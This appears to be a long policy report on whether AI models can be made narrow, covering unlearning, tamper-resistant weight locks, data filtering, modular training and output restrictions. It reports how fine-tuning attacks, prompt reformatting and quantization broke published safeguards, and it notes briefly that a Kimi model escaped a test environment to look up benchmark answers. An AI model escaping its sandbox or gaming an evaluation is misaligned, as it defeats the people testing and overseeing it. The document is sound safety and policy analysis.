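Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers now use "unlearning" for too many things. They would reserve the word for removing the influence of a specified set of data, judged against a model retrained without that data. They consider it useful to teach a model to refuse, scramble its activations or lower the probability of certain answers, but would give these methods other names, such as suppression or obfuscation. On this view, the WMDP benchmark measures whether a developer has suppressed an ability, which is not unlearning.

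Yoon and colleagues' strongest example concerns derived abilities, which are skills a model learned from the data and can apply elsewhere. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's worked mathematics solutions without permission, and then has to remove them. A typical test would ask the model for those solutions, and a model that refused would pass. But it might still be better at mathematics in general because it was trained on them. The researchers therefore want testers to set new problems that aren't in the forget set, try to recover the ability with light fine-tuning, and compare every result with a reference model. If retraining a reference model is too expensive, the developer should name its substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a version saved before the disputed data was added.

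Yoon and colleagues accept that it's enough for a model not to answer when the aim is only to control its outputs, but not when somebody may alter the model or when the data gave it a broader skill. This seems right, especially for weapons. A model might fail every multiple-choice question about a pathogen and still be able to work out why a user's experiment went wrong.

But their preferred definition suits privacy and copyright better than it suits a law on dangerous abilities. They accept that a correctly unlearned model may still answer a question if the same information appears elsewhere in its training data. A developer could therefore perfectly unlearn a thousand virology papers, and the model could still answer questions about the same virology because it was also trained on textbooks.

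A statute that used the word "unlearning" without defining it would also be ambiguous, because researchers disagree about what it means. Ataee and Triantafillou use "untraining" for removing a data set's influence and "unlearning" for removing a broader concept or behaviour. Yoon and colleagues propose nearly the opposite usage.

### What a regulator could infer

If a developer tells an agency that its model has unlearned how to enhance viruses, the agency could reasonably infer that the model does badly on some test of the subject, probably one the developer chose, but not that the model's weights have changed. *K-Bench* includes methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene only while the model is running. These methods may suppress an answer without removing the knowledge behind it.

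The statement is much more useful if the developer has to express it as a result that others can reproduce. For example, the developer might report that after fine-tuning on 600 related facts, the model did no better on 150 independent facts than a model never trained on the subject. This specifies the effort made to recover the knowledge and the standard of comparison, and the agency can repeat the experiment with its own facts. One clear recovery would disprove the claim, while a failure to recover anything would support it only for that amount of effort and only for factual knowledge.

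The agency should also ask which copy of the model the statement describes. Ataee and Triantafillou cite evidence that quantization, a routine way of making a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely, can bring back supposedly unlearned knowledge. A developer could honestly test the full version and sell a compressed one that still contains the unlearned knowledge. The original model may also still exist. Li and colleagues recommend keeping it for approved users such as virologists and security professionals, because knowledge that helps attackers often helps defenders too. That is sensible, but it leaves a model with the dangerous ability on the developer's servers, where somebody could steal it.

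## Can a model be locked against regaining abilities?

A developer that has removed an ability from a model, or never trained it in, may want to stop others from adding it by further training. One way is to alter the weights so that the model stays useful, but training it towards the forbidden ability is very slow or ruins the model. Researchers call this tamper resistance and measure it by how much further training or editing a model withstands before the ability appears.

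A lock only has to make restoring the abilities as expensive as training an equivalent model from scratch, because then nobody has a reason to break it.

### Rehearsing the attack

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adopted that standard for image models. Its method alternates between two loops. In the first, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the forbidden task, as an attacker might, measures how well the copy does, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will do worse. In the second, the developer trains the original on its proper task to repair the damage from the first loop.

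They used this to stop an image classifier from learning to sort a new set of pictures into ten categories. After 20 passes through the new pictures, an unprotected model got 84.8% right, a model trained from scratch 62.7%, and the protected model 15.2%. Guessing would score 10%. The protected model's accuracy on its original task fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the same idea to language models. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with ordinary unlearning. It then repeatedly simulates short attacks of 64 training steps and adjusts the weights θ to minimise

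λ₁ · average over simulated attacks of L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack. L_tamper is low if that model's predictions on dangerous text are still as uncertain as possible, and L_retain is low if the model before the attack still handles ordinary text well. The two λs weight these losses. The choice of L_tamper mattered a lot. When the researchers maximised the attacker's error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack, then fell and stayed low.

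TAR cut Llama 3 8B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5% to 28.1%. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the score after the attack averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for a model treated with RMU. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by about 10 percentage points. An attacker needs only one attack to work, so the average overstates how safe the model was.

### When other people tested the locks

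Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the published TAR model. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, with the training examples in a different random order each time. The best run of each attack brought the biology score above 60%, close to the original model's. Small changes to the training settings made success more consistent, and even training on harmless biology texts largely restored the score.

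An earlier version of the TAR model could regain abilities without retraining. Its score rose from about 25% to over 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format. The later version fixed this, but it often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Its score on a set of mathematics problems was 4.8%, down from 74.4% before treatment. On one test of other kinds of harmful requests, it complied with 18.8%, compared with 4.3% for the original model.

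Qi and colleagues suggest rating locked models the way manufacturers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it. A rating for a locked model would likewise need a limit on effort, and testers would have to try everything possible within that limit.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker trains for longer. They surveyed 15 defences and found that each protects against a limited hypothetical attacker, such as one who trains for 64 steps in the case of TAR. A real attacker chooses how long to train after the model has been released, when the developer can no longer respond.

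They then tried six of the defences on four open models. In all 72 runs, the model gave more harmful answers at the end than at release. On Llama 3.1, at the highest of three learning rates, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. One defence kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 on one model, but that model started with a general ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 without the defence. On another model, the same defence failed, but general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 as harmfulness rose, which would still frustrate an attacker.

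Most of these experiments tested whether a model would keep refusing harmful requests, so the defended models probably still had much of the relevant knowledge. The results are better evidence about narrow behaviour than about narrow capability. Locks of this kind can also fail without any fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known methods to raise the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

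According to *TamperBench* (2026), researchers often report that these defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have found resistance to only several hundred. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, monitors a model throughout an attack instead of only before and after, which makes it harder to pick a stopping point that makes the defence look stronger than it is.

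### Sealing off abilities the model never had

A model trained to be narrow from the start would need a different kind of lock, one that stops it from gaining abilities it never had. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build one.

During training, the algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. A weight with a gradient near zero hardly moves. Language models also contain many small gates, whose response is almost flat when their input is strongly negative. For the weights that feed a gate,

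gradient = c · φ′(u) · h

where u is the gate's input, φ′(u) is the slope of its response, h is the incoming activations, and c depends on the rest of the network. In Llama and Qwen models the slope is 0.5 when u is 0, but its size is only about 0.0004 when u is −10. Pushing u far enough down therefore nearly stops those weights from learning.

To find the right gates, the developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on samples of the forbidden material and records which gates' inputs rise most. The developer then trains the original model to push those inputs down. This training also suppresses forbidden answers and preserves ordinary abilities.

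The researchers tested this on models that had never seen facts about 20 invented authors. An attacker fine-tuned each model on ten facts about each author. The developer had built the lock with either those same facts or ten different ones per author. The table shows how well, out of 100, the attacker could get the model to reproduce the answers while the model kept at least 90% of its general usefulness, so a lower score means a better lock.

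| Model | No lock | Lock built with different facts | Lock built with the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.1 | 27.9 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7 | 86.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 6.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 66.1 | 59.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.5 | 98.4 | 96.1 |

The column for different facts is the realistic one, because a developer can't know what data an attacker will use. In that column, the lock worked very well on one model and fairly well on another, but it made almost no difference on the largest. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the attacker did better against the locked model than against the unlocked one. On a second measure, taken halfway through the attack, the locked version resisted better than the unlocked one for four of the six models, mostly by small margins.

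One reason may be that the seal is only partial. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average slope at the chosen gates fell by about 23% on forbidden text that the developer hadn't used, leaving it far from zero.

Li and colleagues also tested whether gradient sealing stops a model from relearning hazardous biology. After 125 training updates, their sealed model scored 34.1% on WMDP, compared with 65.4% for the unprotected model. But a model protected with RMU scored 34.8% in the same test, even though Che and colleagues had undone much of RMU's effect with stronger attacks. The test was therefore too weak to show whether gradient sealing lasts.

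The most promising result is that three small sealed models learned harmless new material about as well as unsealed ones, so a lock of this kind needn't prevent ordinary customisation.

### Why missing knowledge doesn't guarantee slow learning

A model without dangerous knowledge may still acquire it quickly. In October 2026 Rosati and colleagues proved that measuring how much information a model contains about a forbidden task does not give an inspector a useful guarantee of the minimum number of training steps an attacker would need.

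Their argument starts from the fact that different weights can produce the same model behaviour. For example, a model with two weights, a and b, might turn an input x into a·b·x. The output is x whether a and b are both 1 or a is 10 and b is 0.1. The two versions give the same answers and contain the same information about the task, so the table must assign them the same number of steps.

But they learn at different speeds. In plain gradient descent, the change in each weight is proportional to the size of the other weight. A small training step therefore changes the product a·b by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second. With the same step size, the second version learns about 50 times as fast. The guarantee in the table has to hold for every version, so it can't be longer than the time the fastest one needs.

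Finally, the tiny model described in the previous section contains no information about its task, yet learns it in a single step. So even if an inspector found zero information about a task in a model, which is the best possible result, the inspector could not use the table to guarantee that the model would need more than one step to learn it. This holds whether the developer removed the information or never included it.

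Rosati and colleagues found a similar effect in two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of which had dangerous biology filtered out of its training data. After 293 updates on biology questions, the filtered model answered 58.5% of those questions correctly and the unfiltered model 68.9%. The filtered model reached 69.3% when the researchers rewrote it in an equivalent form before training. On questions held back from training, however, the rewritten model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, so filtering may still have left the rewritten model with less knowledge. These attacks were short and repeated only three times, and they don't show that filtering is useless.

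The proof shows that a guarantee needs an additional argument about training itself, one that limits how much progress an attacker can make throughout the attack. It doesn't show that every model without dangerous knowledge is easy to retrain. Some of the same researchers have worked on guarantees for specified kinds of attack, but an attacker can use a different kind.

### What it costs to break a lock

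A regulator can still ask how much computing it would take to break a particular lock. Researchers usually report the number of training steps, but the computing in each step depends on the size of the model and how much text the step uses. It's easier to work from the total computing, which is roughly six operations per parameter for each token.

The best resistance reported in *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes from filtered training data. Models with about 7 billion parameters withstood up to 10,000 steps of attack, using 300 million tokens. That comes to

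6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

An Nvidia H100 chip can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the software achieves 40% of that speed, the job takes about nine hours on one chip. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 an hour, it costs roughly $18 to $35. That price is plausible because MIRI's treaty proposal values 16 of these chips at about $500,000, or about 90 cents per chip per hour over four years, before electricity, buildings and profit.

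The post puts the cost at about $200 but doesn't show the calculation. Lower efficiency and a few failed attempts could explain the difference between the two figures. Both are far below the $50,000 effort budget used as an example in the first section. The computing used is also about one eight-hundredth of the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval for training, so even very strict limits on computing wouldn't cover it.

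A larger model costs more to retrain. With the same amount of text, a model with 700 billion parameters would take 100 times the computing, which would cost roughly $1,800 to $3,500 at the same prices. But it might need less text, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. The post's author knew of no published measurements of how resistance to retraining changes with model size.

The cost of breaking a lock also falls over time. The post uses Epoch AI's estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three. For a lock to still cost $10,000 to break after three years, it must cost about $27,000 to break today if only hardware improves, or more than $700,000 if both trends apply. The lower figure is probably the better estimate for fine-tuning, because many of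 the better methods help people train new models and may do less to speed up changes to existing ones.

But those methods do lower the cost of training from scratch, which limits how useful any lock can be. Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, cost an estimated $10 million to train. If both trends continued, training an equivalent would cost less than $100,000 within four years, and even a perfect lock on Evo 2 would then be only a modest obstacle.

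These figures leave out data and skilled labour. The post argues that the need for skill is becoming less of a barrier because AI agents increasingly do this kind of engineering. It also points out that a $10,000 computing bill may not deter someone who can afford to make a biological weapon in a laboratory.

### Locks outside the weights

A company that keeps its weights closed can control who retrains the model. The simplest way is not to offer fine-tuning, but that would also stop legitimate customers, such as the tax company, from fine-tuning their assistants.

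A company can instead fine-tune the model for customers on its own computers, after checking the data they supply. Checking the data isn't enough, since training on harmless biology texts largely restored the TAR model's score. The company should also test the finished model for the forbidden ability before the customer can use it. If a problem appears later, the company can withdraw the model.

A third option is to bind the weights to particular hardware. The developer encrypts the weights and lets only approved chips obtain the key, so a customer can run the model on its own premises without having a readable copy. The protection fails if someone extracts the key from a chip.

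| Lock | If the developer publishes the weights | If somebody steals the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance trained into the weights | Remains, until someone spends enough to break it | Remains, if the thief took the locked version |
| No fine-tuning service | Fails | Fails |
| Screened fine-tuning | Fails | Fails |
| Weights bound to hardware | Fails, because users need a readable copy | Holds only if the thief lacks the key and a readable copy |

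*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the general point that access rules can't apply to weights anyone can download. A developer also can't recall copies once the weights are published. A law that lets a company rely on an outside lock would therefore have to forbid that company from publishing the weights.

The law would also need to set security standards for every copy of the model, including any unlocked original. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

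## Can a model be trained to be narrow from the start?

The models that best resisted retraining in the previous section had learned from filtered data, meaning text from which their developers had removed a subject. Filtering can produce block-list narrowness, because the model can still learn everything else. Allow-list narrowness would require training a model on one subject alone, which is much harder.

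### Leaving a subject out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data that contained very little about dangerous biology. They used another language model to list the technical terms in 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. This flagged about 8% of documents. The strict filter removed all of them. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restore those it judged harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training did.

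They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models knew far less about hazardous biology than an unfiltered one but did about as well on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

Anyone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. An agency that used the original test could easily credit a model with knowledge it didn't have.

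The filtered models withstood the attack described in the previous section, which fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. Defences added after training could withstand less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles restored none of the hazardous knowledge, so a customer who adapted such a model for innocent reasons would be unlikely to restore it by accident. Fine-tuning on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text. The computing for the biology attack costs only tens of dollars, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good training data would be harder to get, since WMDP's texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

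These were weak models even for 2025. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the WMDP biology questions, and never trained any of the models to hold a conversation. Removing one document in twelve may also have done damage that standard tests don't detect. The researchers tried to go further by mixing in fake papers containing false biology, but this failed and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

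Filtering also can't narrow an existing model, so the developer has to train a new one. Even these small models took about 2 × 10²² FLOP each, which is enough to need approval under MIRI's proposed treaty. The treaty's cap would prevent developers from replacing today's leading models with filtered versions of the same size.

### When the user supplies the facts

A model trained without any text about a virus can still use information about it from a paper that a user pastes into the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

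Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, none of their defences worked, alone or combined.

Their reply to this weakness is that if a search engine can find a dangerous fact, the user could have found it without the model. This is fair for a single fact on a single page, but less reassuring if the user needs someone to read forty papers and notice which two fit together, since a filtered model keeps its general ability to read and reason.

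A company with closed weights can make use of this weakness. It could keep dangerous knowledge out of its model and store it in a database that the model can consult only for approved virologists. The model's capabilities would stay narrow only as long as nobody else could give it the same documents, so anyone who claims that a filtered model is narrow should state what testers were allowed to put in the prompt.

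### Training against a subject

Even after filtering, a model may pick up some of the forbidden subject from the text that remains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They used a classifier to rank the training documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of the text. Once every 50 training steps, they took some of the most medical of the removed documents and adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting them, the reverse of an ordinary training step.

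They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained without a filter. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed this took.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
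| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model take about 20 times as long to catch up as filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, added little when the researchers applied it after training. Suppression barely affected the models' predictions of general text. It made them worse at biology, though it made the largest model only slightly worse than filtering alone did.

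But as Glarou and Jaggi point out, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pre-training data. At the chip speed assumed in the previous section, one H100 could fine-tune a model of this size on that much text in about half a minute. Undoing filtering alone would take less than two seconds.

The second figure looks hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the two experiments used different tests of relearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions. Glarou and Jaggi mainly tested how well it predicted the next word of a medical paper, and much of that skill comes from learning how such papers are written. When they continued the attack well after the model had passed their test, the largest suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the one that had only been filtered. A regulator who read that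 a safeguard made relearning "20 times harder" would need to know what the model had to relearn and how much text that took.

### Keeping a subject in a removable part

Data filters remove some harmless documents and miss some hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A setting that flags fewer documents would keep more harmless biology in the training data, but also more hazardous biology.

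*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a different approach, in which the model reads everything but the developer controls which weights learn from which text. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserved a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Training then depended on how a document was labelled:

- If the label was biology, the algorithm calculated the gradients as usual but set them to zero everywhere outside the reserved part, so only that part learned from the document.
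- If the label was another subject, the algorithm switched off the reserved part, so the rest of the network learned to manage without it.
- If the label was uncertain, the whole network learned as usual.

At the end they set the reserved weights to zero.

One test of this method used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. After the biology part was deleted, the model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to match one trained normally. That was as much as after a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and seven times as much as after RMU. The method also made the model learn general knowledge about 5% or 6% less efficiently.

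The method's main advantage is that it tolerates bad labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on less than one million tokens of it. Once the labelled Spanish had trained the reserved part, the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the same weights. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all of them.

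Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. Their network has a large core that is always on and a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch each module on or off separately, so one training run yields 16 combinations, each of which would need its own run with filtering.

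A model's score on a removed subject is the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce equally good predictions on that subject, so a score of 1 means that nothing is missing. When only half the training data had labels, the modular network scored 0.60 on the subjects it had switched off, whereas a filtered model scored 0.85. The score may be as high as 0.60 partly because a virology paper, for example, is mostly ordinary scientific English, which the core is meant to learn.

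With complete labels, the modular networks closely matched filtered ones at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They also resisted fine-tuning about as well, although the attack used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that a dangerous ability may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method if it overlaps too much with abilities the developer wants to keep.

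This appeals to companies because they could offer the virology module to approved laboratories and delete it from any weights they published. But the narrow model an inspector examines may be the same network as a general one, with different modules switched on, and the company still holds the general one.

### A commercial test with hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

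*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts to hacking skills and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

The cuts had some effect, since the released model failed twice as many tasks as the uncut one. It also scored lower than DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which got 85.7%, so by this measure Moonshot kept its promise not to push the frontier of open models. But the uncut version scored 57 points higher than K3, and removing the hacking material lowered the score by fewer than 10 points, so the released model kept five-sixths of the improvement.

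The most likely explanation is that exploiting a flaw is mostly programming. Someone has to read code closely, work out what it does with an input its author didn't expect, write a program to produce that input, and try again if the attempt fails. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the new model received much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets better at finding and fixing faults in ordinary software should also get better at finding faults it can exploit.

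The comparison doesn't cleanly test a model that never learned about hacking. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as built on the same base as K3 and different mainly in its later training. If so, anything K3 learned about computer security in pre-training was probably still in the weights. Stricter filtering from the start might have lowered the score further. But K3 had the same base and got only a third of the tasks right, so most of the difference must have come from later training.

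K3's low score also probably reflected a lack of skill rather than a habit of refusing. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. The low score didn't make K3 harmless, either. Constantin reports that in August it broke out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

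A legislature would find it hard to restrict AI that exploits software without also restricting AI that helps secure it. AsiaOne reports that China has proposed restricting exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. Moonshot argues that open models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, but the model that helps them also solves 81% of the exploitation tasks. If the restriction covered general models, it would be difficult to exempt any that are good at programming.

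### Training on one subject only

An allow-list specifies what to include in the training text instead of what to remove, such as virology. A developer who wants a tax model would include only text about tax. This would work only if a model can learn a specialist skill without first learning simpler, more general ones.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark built an artificial puzzle to show how training a narrow model from the start can fail. Each input includes a string of 64 zeros and ones. In each of four easy tasks, the network must determine whether the number of ones in a separate set of four positions is odd or even. In a hard task, it must do the same for all 16 positions together. A network that can do the easy tasks has a shortcut to the hard one, because the total is odd exactly when an odd number of the four sets contain an odd number of ones.

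Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks, and 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, most of them much sooner. None of the 40 networks they trained on the hard task alone learned it, because those networks had no way to discover the intermediate steps.

The researchers call their puzzle fairly contrived and don't claim that all skills are like this. But the evidence on specialists that have to use language supports the same conclusion. In the *Exclusive Unlearning* experiments described earlier, models trained from scratch on a single domain never learned basic language. Roland and colleagues found that an older modular design, which gave each subject its own module but had no shared core, did badly on subjects with little data because each module had to learn ordinary language again from its own documents.

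A tax model would therefore need a core trained on a lot of ordinary text, and that core would be able to do many things besides tax.

### Cutting a general model down

The alternative is to train a general model and then remove what the narrow task doesn't need. Pruning does this by deleting parts of the network, usually those whose removal least harms performance on the task, and then training the rest a little more on that task.

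Michaud and colleagues pruned a network that recognised handwritten digits to make smaller networks for recognising even digits. The original had 2,400 hidden units. Pruned networks could reach 97% accuracy on even digits with fewer than 25 hidden units, which networks trained from scratch or by distillation could not do consistently. The researchers also pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to specialise it in Python programming. For a given size and amount of training data, pruning and retraining worked much better than training from scratch.

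So pruning is a good way to make a small specialist, but these experiments don't establish that the specialist is narrow. Michaud and colleagues didn't test the digit and Python models on anything outside their subjects. In the Python experiment, deleting units at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least useful for Python, once the model had some further training. If the model had kept Python and French in separate sets of units, choosing carefully should have helped. Its skills were apparently spread across the same units, so the remaining units may still support much besides Python.

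The researchers had more success on the artificial puzzles. Before pruning, they trained the network further on the task they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed whole units towards zero unless the task needed them. A little more training after pruning then didn't bring back the other task at all, whereas pruning without the penalty had often left part of it recoverable. In the Python model, the penalty slightly reduced performance and made pruning less damaging at first, but pruning without it and then retraining was more efficient overall. Nobody has yet shown that the penalty removes unwanted skills from a large language model.

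Michaud and colleagues think the answer depends on what general models have learned, which is still unsettled. If a model's breadth comes from many separate, specialised mechanisms, a developer should in principle be able to extract the ones for tax without the rest. If it comes from a single general method of reasoning, a tax model as good as the best general one would need that method and could apply it to other subjects.

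### Rare facts and shared skills

Filtering works better on some kinds of content than others. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups who removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suggests that a scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents keeps a model from learning it. They suggest that a tendency such as rudeness, or a willingness to help with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text.

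A similar distinction applies to skills. Roland and colleagues could separate Lisp from other programming languages, and Lee and colleagues' distilled models resisted relearning multiplication while keeping addition. Each of these skills has recognisable text of its own that a developer can label. Whether a developer can leave out an ability seems to depend on whether the model could still learn it from material the developer needs to keep. Detailed knowledge of how to alter a particular virus can probably be left out, because few other tasks depend on it. General reasoning and programming clearly can't, since they improve with nearly every kind of useful training. Hacking falls in between, because Moonshot could remove some specialist knowledge but not the ordinary programming that makes up a larger share of the skill.

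Help with designing weapons is the best candidate for filtering among the abilities on the Sanders-Casar list. Even then, a developer can withhold the specialist facts but not the general skill of reasoning about chemistry and biology. The other listed abilities depend mostly on skills that customers pay for. A developer that wants to sell those skills and still prevent the harm has to control how people use the model.

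## Do restrictions around a model make it narrow?

A provider can restrict what users get out of a general model without removing the model's abilities. The company behind the tax assistant could use five kinds of restriction.

| Restriction | What it does in the tax assistant | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the model to answer only tax questions | The text itself, and how often the assistant answers a sample of off-topic questions |
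| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline forbidden requests | How often it declines a fixed set of them, both plain and reworded as jailbreaks |
| Classifiers | Smaller models read each question and answer, and block some | The share of forbidden requests they catch, and the share of proper ones they block |
| Routing | Sends blocked questions to a weaker model | Which model answered, and what the weaker one can do |
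| Output list | Discards any output that isn't on a fixed list | The list, the code that enforces it and the record of past outputs |

None of the five restrictions makes a model narrow in capability, because refusal training changes the weights but usually leaves the ability in place, and the other four don't change the weights. The restrictions can still make a system narrow in behaviour, and an output list does this most reliably.

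### Choosing from a list

In October 2026, a startup called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes for mild to moderate acne without a doctor's visit. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face, and the AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Nolla's clinicians handle any other medication, according to Lofton (2026), in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

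Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract, exempts Nolla from this requirement only for the services in the company's written proposal. Every party must sign any change to that proposal.

This arrangement works whether or not the model behind the app is general. An inspector can compare the AI's prescriptions with the list, and pharmacies also have copies of the prescriptions. If the AI prescribed an antibiotic tablet, the prescription would prove the breach. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* is a longer list of the same kind. It names the 190 medicines that Doctronic's AI may renew in Utah, and it leaves out controlled substances, ADHD medications and injectables.

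An inspector should still ask what enforces the list. If ordinary software discards any prescription that isn't on the list, a jailbreak can't get a medicine past it that isn't among the 190. If the list appears only in the model's instructions, it is no stronger than the instructions that Lei and colleagues bypassed by disguising their questions.

The inspector also has to find every other way the model's output can reach a patient. Leib (2026), in *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, reports that Nolla's app produces a "personalized treatment plan" in addition to any prescription. If the AI writes that plan freely, the list doesn't limit what the plan can contain.

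The AI can still choose the wrong item on a list, so the pilot includes medical review. Leib reports that two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which runs up to 500 patients, a physician reviews every case after the prescription goes out. Once that stage ends, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month. Before each move to lighter review, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with the physicians, and get the state's written approval.

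A list suits jobs with few possible answers. The tax company could use one to pick which form a customer should file, but not to explain a customer's return in plain English.

### A mathematical limit on free text

Domain certification, which Emde and colleagues introduced, tries to give a guarantee for systems that write freely. The provider first defines a set F of forbidden answers. For a medical assistant, F might contain sensible answers about geography. It wouldn't contain gibberish, which is off-topic but harmless. A system M then has a domain certificate at level ε if

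M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every answer y in F

where M(y | x) is the probability that the system gives answer y to prompt x. "Every prompt" includes jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. The main model, L, is a capable general one. The guide model, G, is small and has learned only from text in the domain. The system handles each request in four steps:

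1. L proposes an answer y that is N tokens long.
2. The system calculates L(y | x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that G gives it without seeing the prompt.
3. If L(y | x) / G(y) is at most 2^(kN), the user gets the answer. The provider chooses k, and a lower k is stricter.
4. If the ratio is higher, L tries again, up to T times in all. After that the system declines to answer.

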